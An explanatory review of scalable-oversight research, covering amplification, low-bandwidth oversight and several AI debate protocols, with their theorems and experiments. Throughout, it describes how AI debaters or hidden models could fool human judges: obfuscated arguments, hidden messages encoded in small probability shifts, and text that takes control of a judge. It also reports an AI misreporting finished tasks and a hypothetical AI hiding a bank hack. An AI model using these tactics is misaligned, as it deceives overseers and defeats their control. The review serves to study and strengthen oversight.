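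He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a thoughtful AI researcher who had been briefed on the known dangers. He was comfortable assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) contain no attack, but uncomfortable assuming it for 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He was unsure where in between attacks would start to appear.

Random testing can support a claim about the worst case as long as the questions are simple. If 100 million random draws contain no attack, the total probability of drawing an attack is very likely below about 3 in 100 million. No single attack could then be much simpler than 25 bits, however cleverly someone chose it. But the test doesn't rule out attacks among more complex questions, and it applies only to the judge who took it, so a model trained to imitate that judge would need its own test.

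### Meta-execution

The group gains nothing if the person who splits a question has to read all of it first. Christiano avoids this with a procedure called meta-execution. Its basic unit is a message, a short text with pointers to other messages or to other judges. A judge sees each pointer only as a label, such as [green], until they choose to open it. The judge can open a pointer, create a new judge, send someone a message and read the reply, or finish by sending an answer to whoever asked.

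Christiano illustrates the procedure by asking for the smallest element of a list. A group could use the same steps to find the most worrying of the twelve tests in the safety report. The first judge receives a list in which [green] is the first test and [purple] is a list of the other eleven. The judge opens neither and asks a fresh copy for the most worrying test in [purple]. That copy sets aside the first of the eleven and passes the remaining ten to another copy, and so on. The first judge eventually receives an answer as a pointer, [black].

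The first judge then asks a new copy whether [green] or [black] is more worrying, and passes the answer up. The new copy doesn't have to read the two test descriptions either. It can ask further copies to look up how often the model misbehaved in each test. At the bottom of the tree are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is zero. A long, reassuring paragraph in [green] can pass through the whole tree unread.

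A budget keeps the recursion from going on forever, as it could in HCH. The first judge might start with a billion operations. Opening or sending a message uses one operation, and a judge who asks a question must give part of the remaining budget to the judge who answers. A judge who runs out has to reply at once, if only to explain that the budget was too small.

### Low-bandwidth oversight

Most descriptions of amplification give the human judge between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as possible. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calls this high-bandwidth oversight. Drawing on comments by the researcher Wei Dai, he argues that Christiano's security argument requires the much more restrictive low-bandwidth oversight, in which the judge can only process inputs from a fixed, finite set. The restriction covers the replies to subquestions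 as well as the original question, and anything outside the set has to be passed through the tree unread.

Saunders converts Christiano's two estimates into approximate lengths:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
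| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The question "Do all twelve tests assume that the model cannot detect testing?" has eleven words, slightly more than Christiano felt comfortable with. At the same number of bits per word, a four-page summary of 1,500 words would contain about 4,000 bits, compared with the 27 bits he felt comfortable with.

The limit is this strict because corruption can spread. If one copy of a high-bandwidth judge reads an attack, it can pass the attack on to other copies, and a larger tree makes it more likely that at least one copy goes wrong. Saunders notes that Christiano still thought high-bandwidth oversight might work if other techniques could secure the final trained model despite an insecure overseer.

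Because the set of inputs is finite, someone could record the human's response to every possible input and replace the human with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a vast network of lookup tables could perform a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth judges could. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the discussion that followed, Wei Dai (2018) asked why anyone would use people as "human transistors" when a programmer could write the algorithm. Christiano replied that the algorithm might be far too slow to run, in which case training a model to imitate its results could make it practical. He added that people who read small inputs can still express much more than a programmer can write by hand.

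Limiting the length of each message does not limit the conversation as a whole. In a later discussion of HCH, one participant argued that it is much harder to make a convincing case for a worldview in 280 characters than in a book. Another replied that the first 280 characters only have to make the reader ask for more. Having a fresh copy of the judge read each message would weaken this tactic, but a judge who asks several questions still reads several replies. Wei Dai added that a hostile AI system outside the tree could search for a text that looks harmless but, once split up, leads some judge inside to write the dangerous question.

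Restricting what judges see can also make the whole system less secure, even as it makes each judge more secure. Saunders pointed out that judges with less information may find it harder to detect malicious inputs and keep them out. A reviewer who reads all four pages of the misleading summary might notice that it mentions every failure late and in euphemisms. Reviewers who saw only ten-word fragments would miss that pattern unless someone thought to ask about the order.

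### Skills that cannot be split

The claim that hard questions split into simpler ones is least convincing for skills that people can't explain. Wei Dai proposed the case of a translator, who learns from many examples and can use that knowledge only by translating. Christiano accepted this case. If no one may read a whole French sentence, no one can apply a translator's feel for French, and the translation gets worse. After enough rounds of amplification, the group may know no French and can only recommend consulting a dictionary.

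Christiano proposed to split tasks anyway and accept the loss. This leaves what he calls an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to the billion or so most common questions. The scheme depends on whether this overseer is universal, meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily capable, even if they lack particular knowledge. They could make up for lost skills by learning to use outside sources, including human experts. Christiano gave about even odds that, if amplification works at all, it will depend on a small core of reasoning that people explicitly understand, rather than a messier core learned from people.

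Saunders describes an encouraging informal experiment, three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about the contents of an image. One debater says that the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports this with a claim about the angle between two lines, and continues down to a single pixel, which the judge may check. Saunders quotes Christiano's conclusion that the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggested that amplification could classify images too. But this way of classifying an image is nothing like how a person recognises a cat. Saunders concludes that low-bandwidth oversight no longer teaches an AI system to reason as people do. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the system would learn from that.

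Wei Dai argues that cooperation may be one of the skills that can't be split into small parts. To be helpful, a person forms an impression of the user, works out what a request means, and weighs the user's instructions against the user's values and need to stay in control. Much of this relies on knowledge that people can't put into words. Judges who see only fragments would take requests too literally and often fail to notice that a sentence was ambiguous. They could try to learn these skills from people outside the tree, but they would face the same dilemma, because long exchanges risk corrupting those people and short ones don't convey enough.

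Christiano gives the example of a user who asks an AI system to make some money, and the system hacks into a bank undetected. He considers this a failure of competence that a reasonably able system would avoid. It would count as uncooperative only if the system had hidden the theft so that the user could not correct it. Christiano hopes that a small core can reliably avoid that kind of behaviour and become more competent as it grows. He agreed that such a core could not reliably detect ambiguity at first, and called Wei Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive.

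Wei Dai also asked Christiano to show how the group would interpret a sentence about some undisciplined children who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". In Christiano's sketch, a judge divides the list of words in two, asks copies for the plausible meanings of each half, and asks which combinations are plausible. This finds the obvious reading, that some of the undisciplined children were restless. Christiano admitted that the group would have to go much deeper to find the other reading, that undisciplined children in general were restless.

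If the group chose the wrong meaning, it would also have trouble locating the mistake. A programmer debugging translation software can see that an intermediate result makes no sense, but judges who never see enough of the sentence lack that intuition. Saunders suggested working backwards from a known correct answer and asking at each point which reply would have to change. Wei Dai doubted that this would be practical, because the trees are exponentially large and the error may lie in how the question was split. If the whole field of linguistics were wrong about some concept, every copy would make the same mistake. Splitting the question would then remove some opportunities for manipulation but leave a systematic error in place.

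### Cooperative members in an uncooperative group

Christiano saw two ways a group of judges could become uncooperative even if every judge in it stayed cooperative. Patterns of behaviour that spread well through the group could come to dominate it, whether or not they serve the user. The group could also take a series of steps that are each sensible but together amount to dangerous optimisation. He hoped applying reliability and security amplification to the group would deal with the spreading patterns, but thought preventing dangerous optimisation required a better theoretical understanding.

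To illustrate dangerous optimisation, he imagines a judge who asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description, V, of the user's values. The judge then asks which behaviour is best according to V. Both questions sound harmless, but V is only an approximation. If the user found out what the group was doing, they would correct it, and the correction would lower the group's score according to V. The group therefore has a reason to mislead the user, although no member wants to.

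In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano recommended asking what to do given that V is the current best guess about the user's values. A group that answers this question has a reason to gather more information from the user and to keep the user able to object. Small tasks need the same care. For example, a judge should ask for the advantages and drawbacks of the fastest way to make toast as well as the method itself. Christiano agreed that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", and said he did not know exactly how a judge should behave to prevent this.

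Greater power can also give a group motives that its members would not have alone. An honest person with ordinary resources rarely has much to gain by manipulating others. A vast organisation of copies of that person might foresee a disaster and decide that it had no time to persuade people honestly. One critic of HCH gave the extreme example of copies who know that only the output "42" will save the world. Asked for the capital of France, they would answer "42", because the person they copy would too. Keeping the questions small does not prevent this, because the group is acting on its own motives rather than responding to an attack.

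### The exchange with Yudkowsky

The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that the members' good intentions could affect what the group does. His *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) calls the tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. The system as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person doesn't, and so can't use it to express a preference about what to order in a restaurant. In the same way, a judge who doesn't understand what the tree is doing can't steer it towards good ends.

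Yudkowsky asked how people who start out knowing only arithmetic, and who each have one day, enough to learn some algebra, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. He knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the method in a design. If the tree of people did invent it, they would be running a program they didn't understand, and couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or ill.

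Christiano replied that his argument does not assume that aligned parts always make an aligned system. He thinks misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He wants to start with weak agents that don't perform such optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and repeat. The disagreement is then about whether people can split intellectual work finely enough to do this. He suggested settling it with experiments on simple tasks, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

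Yudkowsky and Christiano largely agreed about the danger of manipulation from within the tree. Yudkowsky imagined a tree that searches for whatever its members will approve of. If the tree were much cleverer than its members, he expected it to learn to manipulate them, since people of below-average intelligence with one day to think "are not secure systems". Christiano accepted that aligned members can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that amplification works only if it can add ability without introducing such optimisation.

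Yudkowsky also objected that the tree has no outside measure of success. He compared it to a program that plays the board game Go slightly better when it runs for longer. A developer could train a second program to produce immediately what the first produces after running longer, and repeat this many times. But if the original program would stop improving at some point however long it ran, its successors would stop improving too, and nobody would know without a score from real games. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. He considered this acceptable because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually.

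Using models in place of the judges creates another opening for attack. Yudkowsky imagines a tree that sends a quadrillion messages, in which a hostile model could corrupt the result by altering a billion of them while imitating people faithfully 99.9999% of the time. He estimates that establishing with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the model was unfaithful would take about seven million comparisons with a real person, each requiring a day of that person's work. Christiano thought better mathematics could reduce this to a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad model, but by then he had more hope for methods that inspect how a model works than for comparing the outputs of many models.

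Inspection would also face what Yudkowsky calls the X-and-only-X problem. Suppose a model writes a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also uses the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. A judge can easily test whether the program solves the puzzle, but establishing that it does nothing else is much harder. Christiano's answer was to have a more capable overseer examine the reasoning of the model that wrote the program, though he considered that examination a hard problem in its own right.

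### Early experiments

The first experiments tested whether splitting works at all. In 2018 OpenAI trained models on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network, without giving them the correct answers. The models learned only from a procedure that combined answers to smaller pieces, and did about as well as models trained on correct answers. However, the developers already knew how to combine the pieces, and the tasks contained no persuasive text. The results support the claim that training can copy the answers from a tree of subquestions into a single model, but provide no evidence about security.

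Ought, a research non-profit, studied whether a group could solve a difficult problem if each member had only a short time and no overview of the whole. It called this way of splitting work factored cognition. Saunders gives the example of someone who has 15 minutes to solve a textbook mathematics problem by delegating to people who don't know the subject and also have 15 minutes each. He regarded Ought's experiments as tests of high-bandwidth oversight, in which people can read freely. If splitting fails under those conditions, it will also fail when people can read only ten words, but even if it succeeds, the pieces still have to become much smaller before the security argument applies.

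Ought later moved from factored cognition, in which the tree works out an answer and a model learns to imitate it, to factored evaluation, in which the model proposes an answer and the tree scores it. Factored evaluation puts more pressure on the judges, because a model rewarded by the tree can learn to give answers that the tree wrongly accepts. One participant in the debate about low-bandwidth oversight suggested that Ought run an experiment in which a malicious expert recommends deceptive actions to a tree of judges in a simulated environment. This would have tested the security argument much more directly.

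### Leaf questions that still need judgment

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues revisited these assumptions while considering how to check alignment research done by AI agents. The 2018 proposals assume that one person can answer each subquestion clearly and correctly. For the safety report, one subquestion might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new model. This question is short and concerns a single experiment, but experts would disagree about the answer, and a wrong answer could invalidate every conclusion that depends on the experiment.

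Splitting still helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no one yet knows how far this is true of alignment research. Christiano's measure of complexity doesn't settle this, because it depends on how often a question comes up. "Is this experiment relevant?" is very common, and therefore simple by that measure, but most people may answer it wrongly in the same direction. Even if security amplification succeeded completely and no judge was ever corrupted, the group could still confidently return a wrong answer.

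The judges may also face mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues describe an AI agent that tests another model for hidden scheming in a file named scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model. A human reviewer might not think to ask about file names, and a judge who sees only the results has no reason to. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues consider many current errors of this kind fairly easy to catch, but expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

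Combining the answers causes a separate problem. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, a claim rests on a deductive argument, so someone who has checked the steps can accept the conclusion. The parts of a safety assessment, however, are probabilities, and their errors may be related. Suppose the reviewer starts with even odds that the new model is scheming, and each of the twelve tests halves those odds. If the reviewer treats the tests as independent, the probability falls to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that the model can recognise tests, which would make all twelve uninformative, the probability is about 5%, roughly 200 times higher, even if each judge described their own test correctly.

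Comparing the twelve tests two at a time would take 66 comparisons and could reveal some shared assumptions, but it could miss others. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the results of a group of tests can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The tests form more than 4,000 groups of two or more, and a judge would have to know what to look for in each. The dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every test that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at the same time.

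Bowkis and colleagues discuss several ways to make the task manageable. Safety engineers in other fields have proposed using diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record which pieces of evidence depend on which, but these help only with dependencies someone has identified. An AI agent could select a few key studies for people to read, but people would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have far less to read and fewer correlations to account for. But if all the original studies shared a false assumption, the condensed versions could repeat it and still receive a perfect score.

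## Debate as a path through a tree of claims

Debate examines only a small fraction of the questions in its tree, while amplification answers all of them. One AI system splits a claim into parts, an opponent picks the part to attack, and they repeat this until a human judge can settle a single leaf question. The judge's trust in the outcome should depend on how well the opponent chooses which parts to attack.

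### One leaf in a million

If every claim in a tree splits into two parts, 20 times over, the tree has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, leaf questions. A judge who spent a minute on each would need almost nine years of full-time work. A debate follows only one branch at each split, so it reaches a single leaf after 20 choices.

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how one leaf can be enough. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,048,576. The right answer is 82,025, but Alice, the first debater, says 82,026. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 43,390 for the lower half and 38,635 for the upper. Hers have to add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong, and Bob, her opponent, picks that half. Alice then has to split her false figure in two, and again at least one new figure must be false. After 20 rounds the range contains a single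 number, and Alice is wrong about whether it is prime. The judge has checked 20 additions and tested one number. If Alice had given the right count, Bob would have had no false half to pick, so her best strategy is to tell the truth.

If only one leaf in the tree is false, a judge who checks a leaf at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Bob finds it every time, but only because he can count the primes himself and so can tell in each round which half is wrong.

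### Debate and PSPACE

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a precise version of this argument. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems that such a program can solve alone form the class P. If an AI system may also show the program a solution to check, the program can settle problems in the class NP, such as whether a huge sudoku grid can be completed, because a solution that might take a very long time to find is still quick to check.

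An opponent allows the program to settle harder claims, such as that there is a plan to which no objection succeeds. If the debaters alternate for more rounds, the claim takes the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

Alice can open with a statement x₀ such that, whatever reply x₁ Bob gives, she can make a further statement x₂, and so on, until H accepts her answer to the question q.

When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. One problem in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win from a given Go position when the number of moves is limited. A novice can't tell by looking at the board, but can watch two perfect players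 finish the game and count the score. The judge doesn't have to read the whole exchange, since *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of queries needed grows only logarithmically.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake at a leaf. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy. It suggests that a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve, but real debaters may be unable to find the winning moves, and judges may not recognise them.

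### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

With real debaters and judges, debate relies on a premise instead of the theorem, namely that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This premise holds only if Bob can find the flaw in a false statement and the judge recognises it once Bob points it out.

Irving and colleagues tested the premise on images of handwritten digits. Two debaters, both programs, saw the whole image and named different digits, one of them correct. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

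The liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Without this rule, the liar won whenever the judge guessed any wrong digit, and the honest side's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. With the rule, most successful lies claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. The honest side could see a dark spot where an 8 would have had a line, but could not show it to the judge. A lie can therefore succeed because the rules prevent the opponent from presenting the evidence against it.

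Debates in ordinary language give dishonest debaters more ways to mislead. In experiments reported in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), people debated physics problems in front of judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. Some dishonest debaters made an ambiguous statement early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved at an earlier point in the debate. The copy has not seen what came later, so its answers will expose a later change of meaning. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could take the copy's place.

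Other dishonest debaters made claims that were each true but misleading as a whole. Their opponents could not refute any single claim, so the researchers let either side choose to debate which answer the claims supported when taken together.

Even this does not help if the debater's answer is correct and the manipulation concerns something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many ways to win honestly and can choose among them to serve a hidden aim. Suppose the safety report from the earlier sections correctly concludes that the new model is safe. The system defending the report could pick only examples that also make a competitor's model look dangerous. The reviewer would correctly approve the report but also come to believe that the competitor's model is dangerous, a claim nobody had examined. Bob has no lie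 to refute, and because he wants to win this debate, he has little reason to object to a side effect that does not change the verdict.

A dishonest debater may also win by raising points until the judge runs out of patience and falls back on a first impression, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes. In other debates, every new argument is so surprising and persuasive that the judge sides with whoever spoke last. Irving and colleagues noted that developers could measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement.

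The most extreme case is a debater that takes control of the judge through text alone. Irving and colleagues thought a single short sentence was unlikely to do this, so Bob would have time to warn the judge. They also hoped early successes would be noticeable, for instance if one side suddenly won every debate. They conceded that noticing them would come too late if the first success freed the system from human control.

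In an online discussion, Wei Dai objected that a judge might have a flaw that no opponent's words can undo. Wei Dai compared the judge to network software with a buffer overflow, a bug that lets an oversized message overwrite memory and take control of the program. If human judgment has a similar flaw, Bob's warning is useless because the judge can no longer consider it properly. The other participant had suggested that mystifying a judge is harder than exposing someone who is doing it. Wei Dai replied that this assumes away a large class of flaws and asked for a reason to believe it or a safe way to test it, but the other participant had neither.

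### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for one tactic, the obfuscated argument. This is a flawed argument split into so many plausible steps that no one can find the faulty one. Both debaters may know the conclusion is false without being able to say where the argument goes wrong.

Suppose Alice claims that a twelve-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. The smaller prime must be below a million. Alice argues that no number in the lower half of this range divides hers, and that no number in the upper half does. The debaters keep halving the range until, after 20 rounds, only one candidate is left. Each leaf of the tree is a claim that one candidate does not divide Alice's number, and exactly one of the million or so leaves is false.

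Bob can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, using tests that don't find a factor. But to pick the right half, he has to know where the factor is. A computer can easily find it for a twelve-digit number, but no known method would do so in a reasonable time for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. If Bob has to guess in a tree with about a million leaves, he will reach the false leaf about once in a million debates. In the rest, the judge checks a true statement and Alice wins.

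The tactic also works without prime numbers. To defend a false claim F, Alice can choose any statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and then assert both A and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. Alice can split each assertion again in a similar way. However deep the tree gets, exactly one leaf is false, and at depth 20 each leaf has a 99.9999% chance of being true. A judge who checked 1,000 random leaves would find the false one about 0.1% of the time.

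In the physics debates, Alice could do this informally. She looked for a subclaim that was probably true if her answer was right, but about equally likely to be true or false if her answer was wrong. She then argued for that subclaim and repeated the process. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

A dishonest Bob can insist that a sound argument has a mistake somewhere, so the judge can't solve the problem by siding with a debater who says this. Honest arguments in the experiments were also long. Two had about 30 steps each with less than half the tree written out, and the largest disagreement at any leaf was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%. That difference is enough to decide the debate, because if 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only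 29%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a leaf to rule for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

They concluded that people can trust debate only when a random search would find a flaw. The argument must be either small or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can rely only on conclusions in the complexity class MA, and no longer on all of PSPACE. Roughly, MA contains the problems whose answers have proofs short enough to write out and check in full. Amplification has the same difficulty, because a tree may include subquestions that the model can't answer.

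### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) restored a guarantee for debaters with limited computing power by making Alice write out the entire argument. Bob reads all of it and points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. For the twelve-digit number, Alice would need a line for each of a million candidates, and Bob could find the false line by trying them all. For RSA-2048, she couldn't write the argument down, so she couldn't use the tactic.

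In this protocol, the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same regardless of the argument's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Its developers could train it by showing human raters a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract.

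The protocol also handles steps that involve chance, which the 2018 version could not. If Alice chooses the outcome of each uncertain step, she can make every step plausible while the final result is very improbable. Now she states a probability for each step, and both debaters contribute a random number between 0 and 1. The fractional part of the sum of the two numbers decides the outcome, so neither debater can influence it if the other's number is truly random.

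Bob can successfully challenge one of Alice's probabilities only if it is off by more than a set margin. Holland and colleagues show that Alice can use this margin to convey something the judge did not ask about. She shifts each probability slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. Each shift reveals very little, but the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without reducing her chance of winning. Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also check for persistent bias over several rounds, which limits this particular strategy.

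Debate's main attraction was that the debaters could skip most of the tree of claims, and they lose this if they have to write everything down. For example, a programmer defending a large software change would have to document how and why every part of it works. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies a related protocol with a single AI system and no opponent.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to exploring a single path, but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The protocol has six steps:

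1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice receives a small initial reward if her answer matches a random draw from this probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
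4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's new probabilities and works out what it implies for the original claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks the subclaim to debate next, and Bob has to defend his probability for it. The stakes increase from round to round.
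6. At the leaf, the protocol compares Bob's probability with the human judge's answer.

Suppose Alice again claims that the product of two primes is prime. Bob runs a fast test and gives her claim a probability of zero. Alice says that this is too low, splits the range of possible factors in half, and claims that neither half contains one. Bob doesn't know which half contains a factor, so he gives each of her two claims a 50% chance of being true, but he gives zero probability to both being true. These probabilities are consistent with his first one, so Alice gains nothing.

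Alice picks the lower half and splits it again. Bob now gives each quarter a 75% chance of containing no factor, and gives a 50% chance that neither quarter contains one, which is also consistent. At the bottom of the tree, he gives a particular candidate a 99.9999% chance of not being a factor. The judge almost always confirms that it isn't, and Alice gains about a millionth of the final stake. About once in a million debates, she lands on the factor and loses nearly the whole stake. Her average gain is zero, even though neither debater found the flaw. She could do better only by locating the factor more accurately than Bob.

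A dishonest Bob could use the same method against a true claim by spreading his doubt so thinly across the subclaims that no single probability is far off. The protocol therefore needs a stability condition. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means the conclusion depends less on any one subclaim.

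Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds are favourable, a sixth of all the studies would have to switch from favourable to unfavourable to eliminate the majority. That sixth is a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. When a conclusion requires all its subclaims to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims.

The theorem has two halves. First, suppose that Alice can answer every subclaim in her tree and that every split is ρ-stable. If the tree has d levels, she can then earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, whatever Bob does. Second, for every strategy that Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average reward to at most

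P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where P is the share of questions that she answers correctly. The margin η shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. Lying therefore costs Alice part of the reward that she could have earned honestly. The second half does not require stability, so the protocol remains safe when Alice's argument is too delicate, but an honest Alice may then lose.

If training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob always responds as well as possible to Alice's strategy, and the conditions on Alice's tree fail for at most ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, then she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The developers choose the tolerance ε. With ρ = 4, d = 3 levels and ε = 1%, Alice is right more than 95% of the time, provided the conditions fail for no more than one question in 25,600.

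Other limits matter more in practice. The bound on Bob's effort increases at least eightfold with each additional subclaim in a split, so each split must have only a few parts. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the true answers. Nobody has those answers, so the proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but not how to train him. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for any particular one, and it assumes that human judgments at the leaves are correct. The current theorem dates from July 2026, when three of the researchers corrected a mistake in how the first version defined stability.

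Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such debaters. They used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long texts, with larger models as judges at the leaves. Either the prover learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, or the debates stopped being informative. Guan and Hou argue that small scale was not the only cause, because the theory assumes near-perfect responses that ordinary training does not produce. Their experiment can't establish this, since such a small model may be unable to play the estimator's role at all. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. The result does show that training may not find an honest equilibrium even when the reward scheme has one.

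### How sensitive an argument can be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the protocol and removed some of these limits. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses immediately, or pick a subclaim at random and continue.

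Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrongly counted, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking one of the 66 at random. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rule lets him reject that argument as too sensitive.

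For less symmetrical arguments, Bob calculates how likely he should be to pick each subclaim. If Alice's answer is false, his chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ at every level, where ρ is the same measure of sensitivity as in prover-estimator debate. Over d levels, the probability that he catches her is at least 1/ρᵈ. A tree with three levels and 99 papers at each split has 970,299 leaves, nearly as many as the two-way tree of depth 20. But with ρ = 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer in each debate, and over 200 debates he would catch it with a probability of about 96%.

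This guarantee applies to each question separately. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier than if Bob had to adapt to every change in Alice's strategy.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit for protocols that treat human judgment as a black box, meaning that they can use people's answers to questions but no knowledge of how people reach them. Checking such a tree then takes on the order of ρᵈ questions. In a two-way tree where both halves of every claim must be true, ρ is 2, so a depth of 20 requires about a million questions. Bob then does no better than someone who checks every leaf, unless he can work out for himself which half is false. This supports the conclusion that Barnes and Christiano reached from their physics debates. Scientific claims with a lot of independent evidence may pass the test, but a long chain of reasoning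 in which every step matters will not. For mathematical steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

### Disagreement resolution

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, presented in July 2026) replaces the contest with a method borrowed from human mediation, in which a third party helps two people settle a dispute without ruling on it. Two AI consultants start with different answers to a question. In each turn, they read each other's arguments, identify the crux of the disagreement, and state how confident they are. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads it and gives the final answer.

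Jiang and colleagues compared this with a debate in which neither consultant could change sides. They used 620 cases in which two models had independently given different answers to an expert-level multiple-choice question and exactly one answer was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each pair of consultants, averaged over judges and question sets.

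| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The reported average gain over debate is 12.9 percentage points, and disagreement resolution did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, consultants and question set. But most of the gain comes from one pair of consultants. With the other pair, the judge did better after reading two separate arguments with no discussion. Debate was also a weak baseline. One of the two proposed answers was always correct, so choosing between them at random would have been right half the time. Always trusting Claude or Kimi would have beaten every procedure on average.

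The benefit also depended on how strong the judge was. In another comparison, which used GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a strong judge can learn from the conflict, while a weak one finds it easier to check an agreement.

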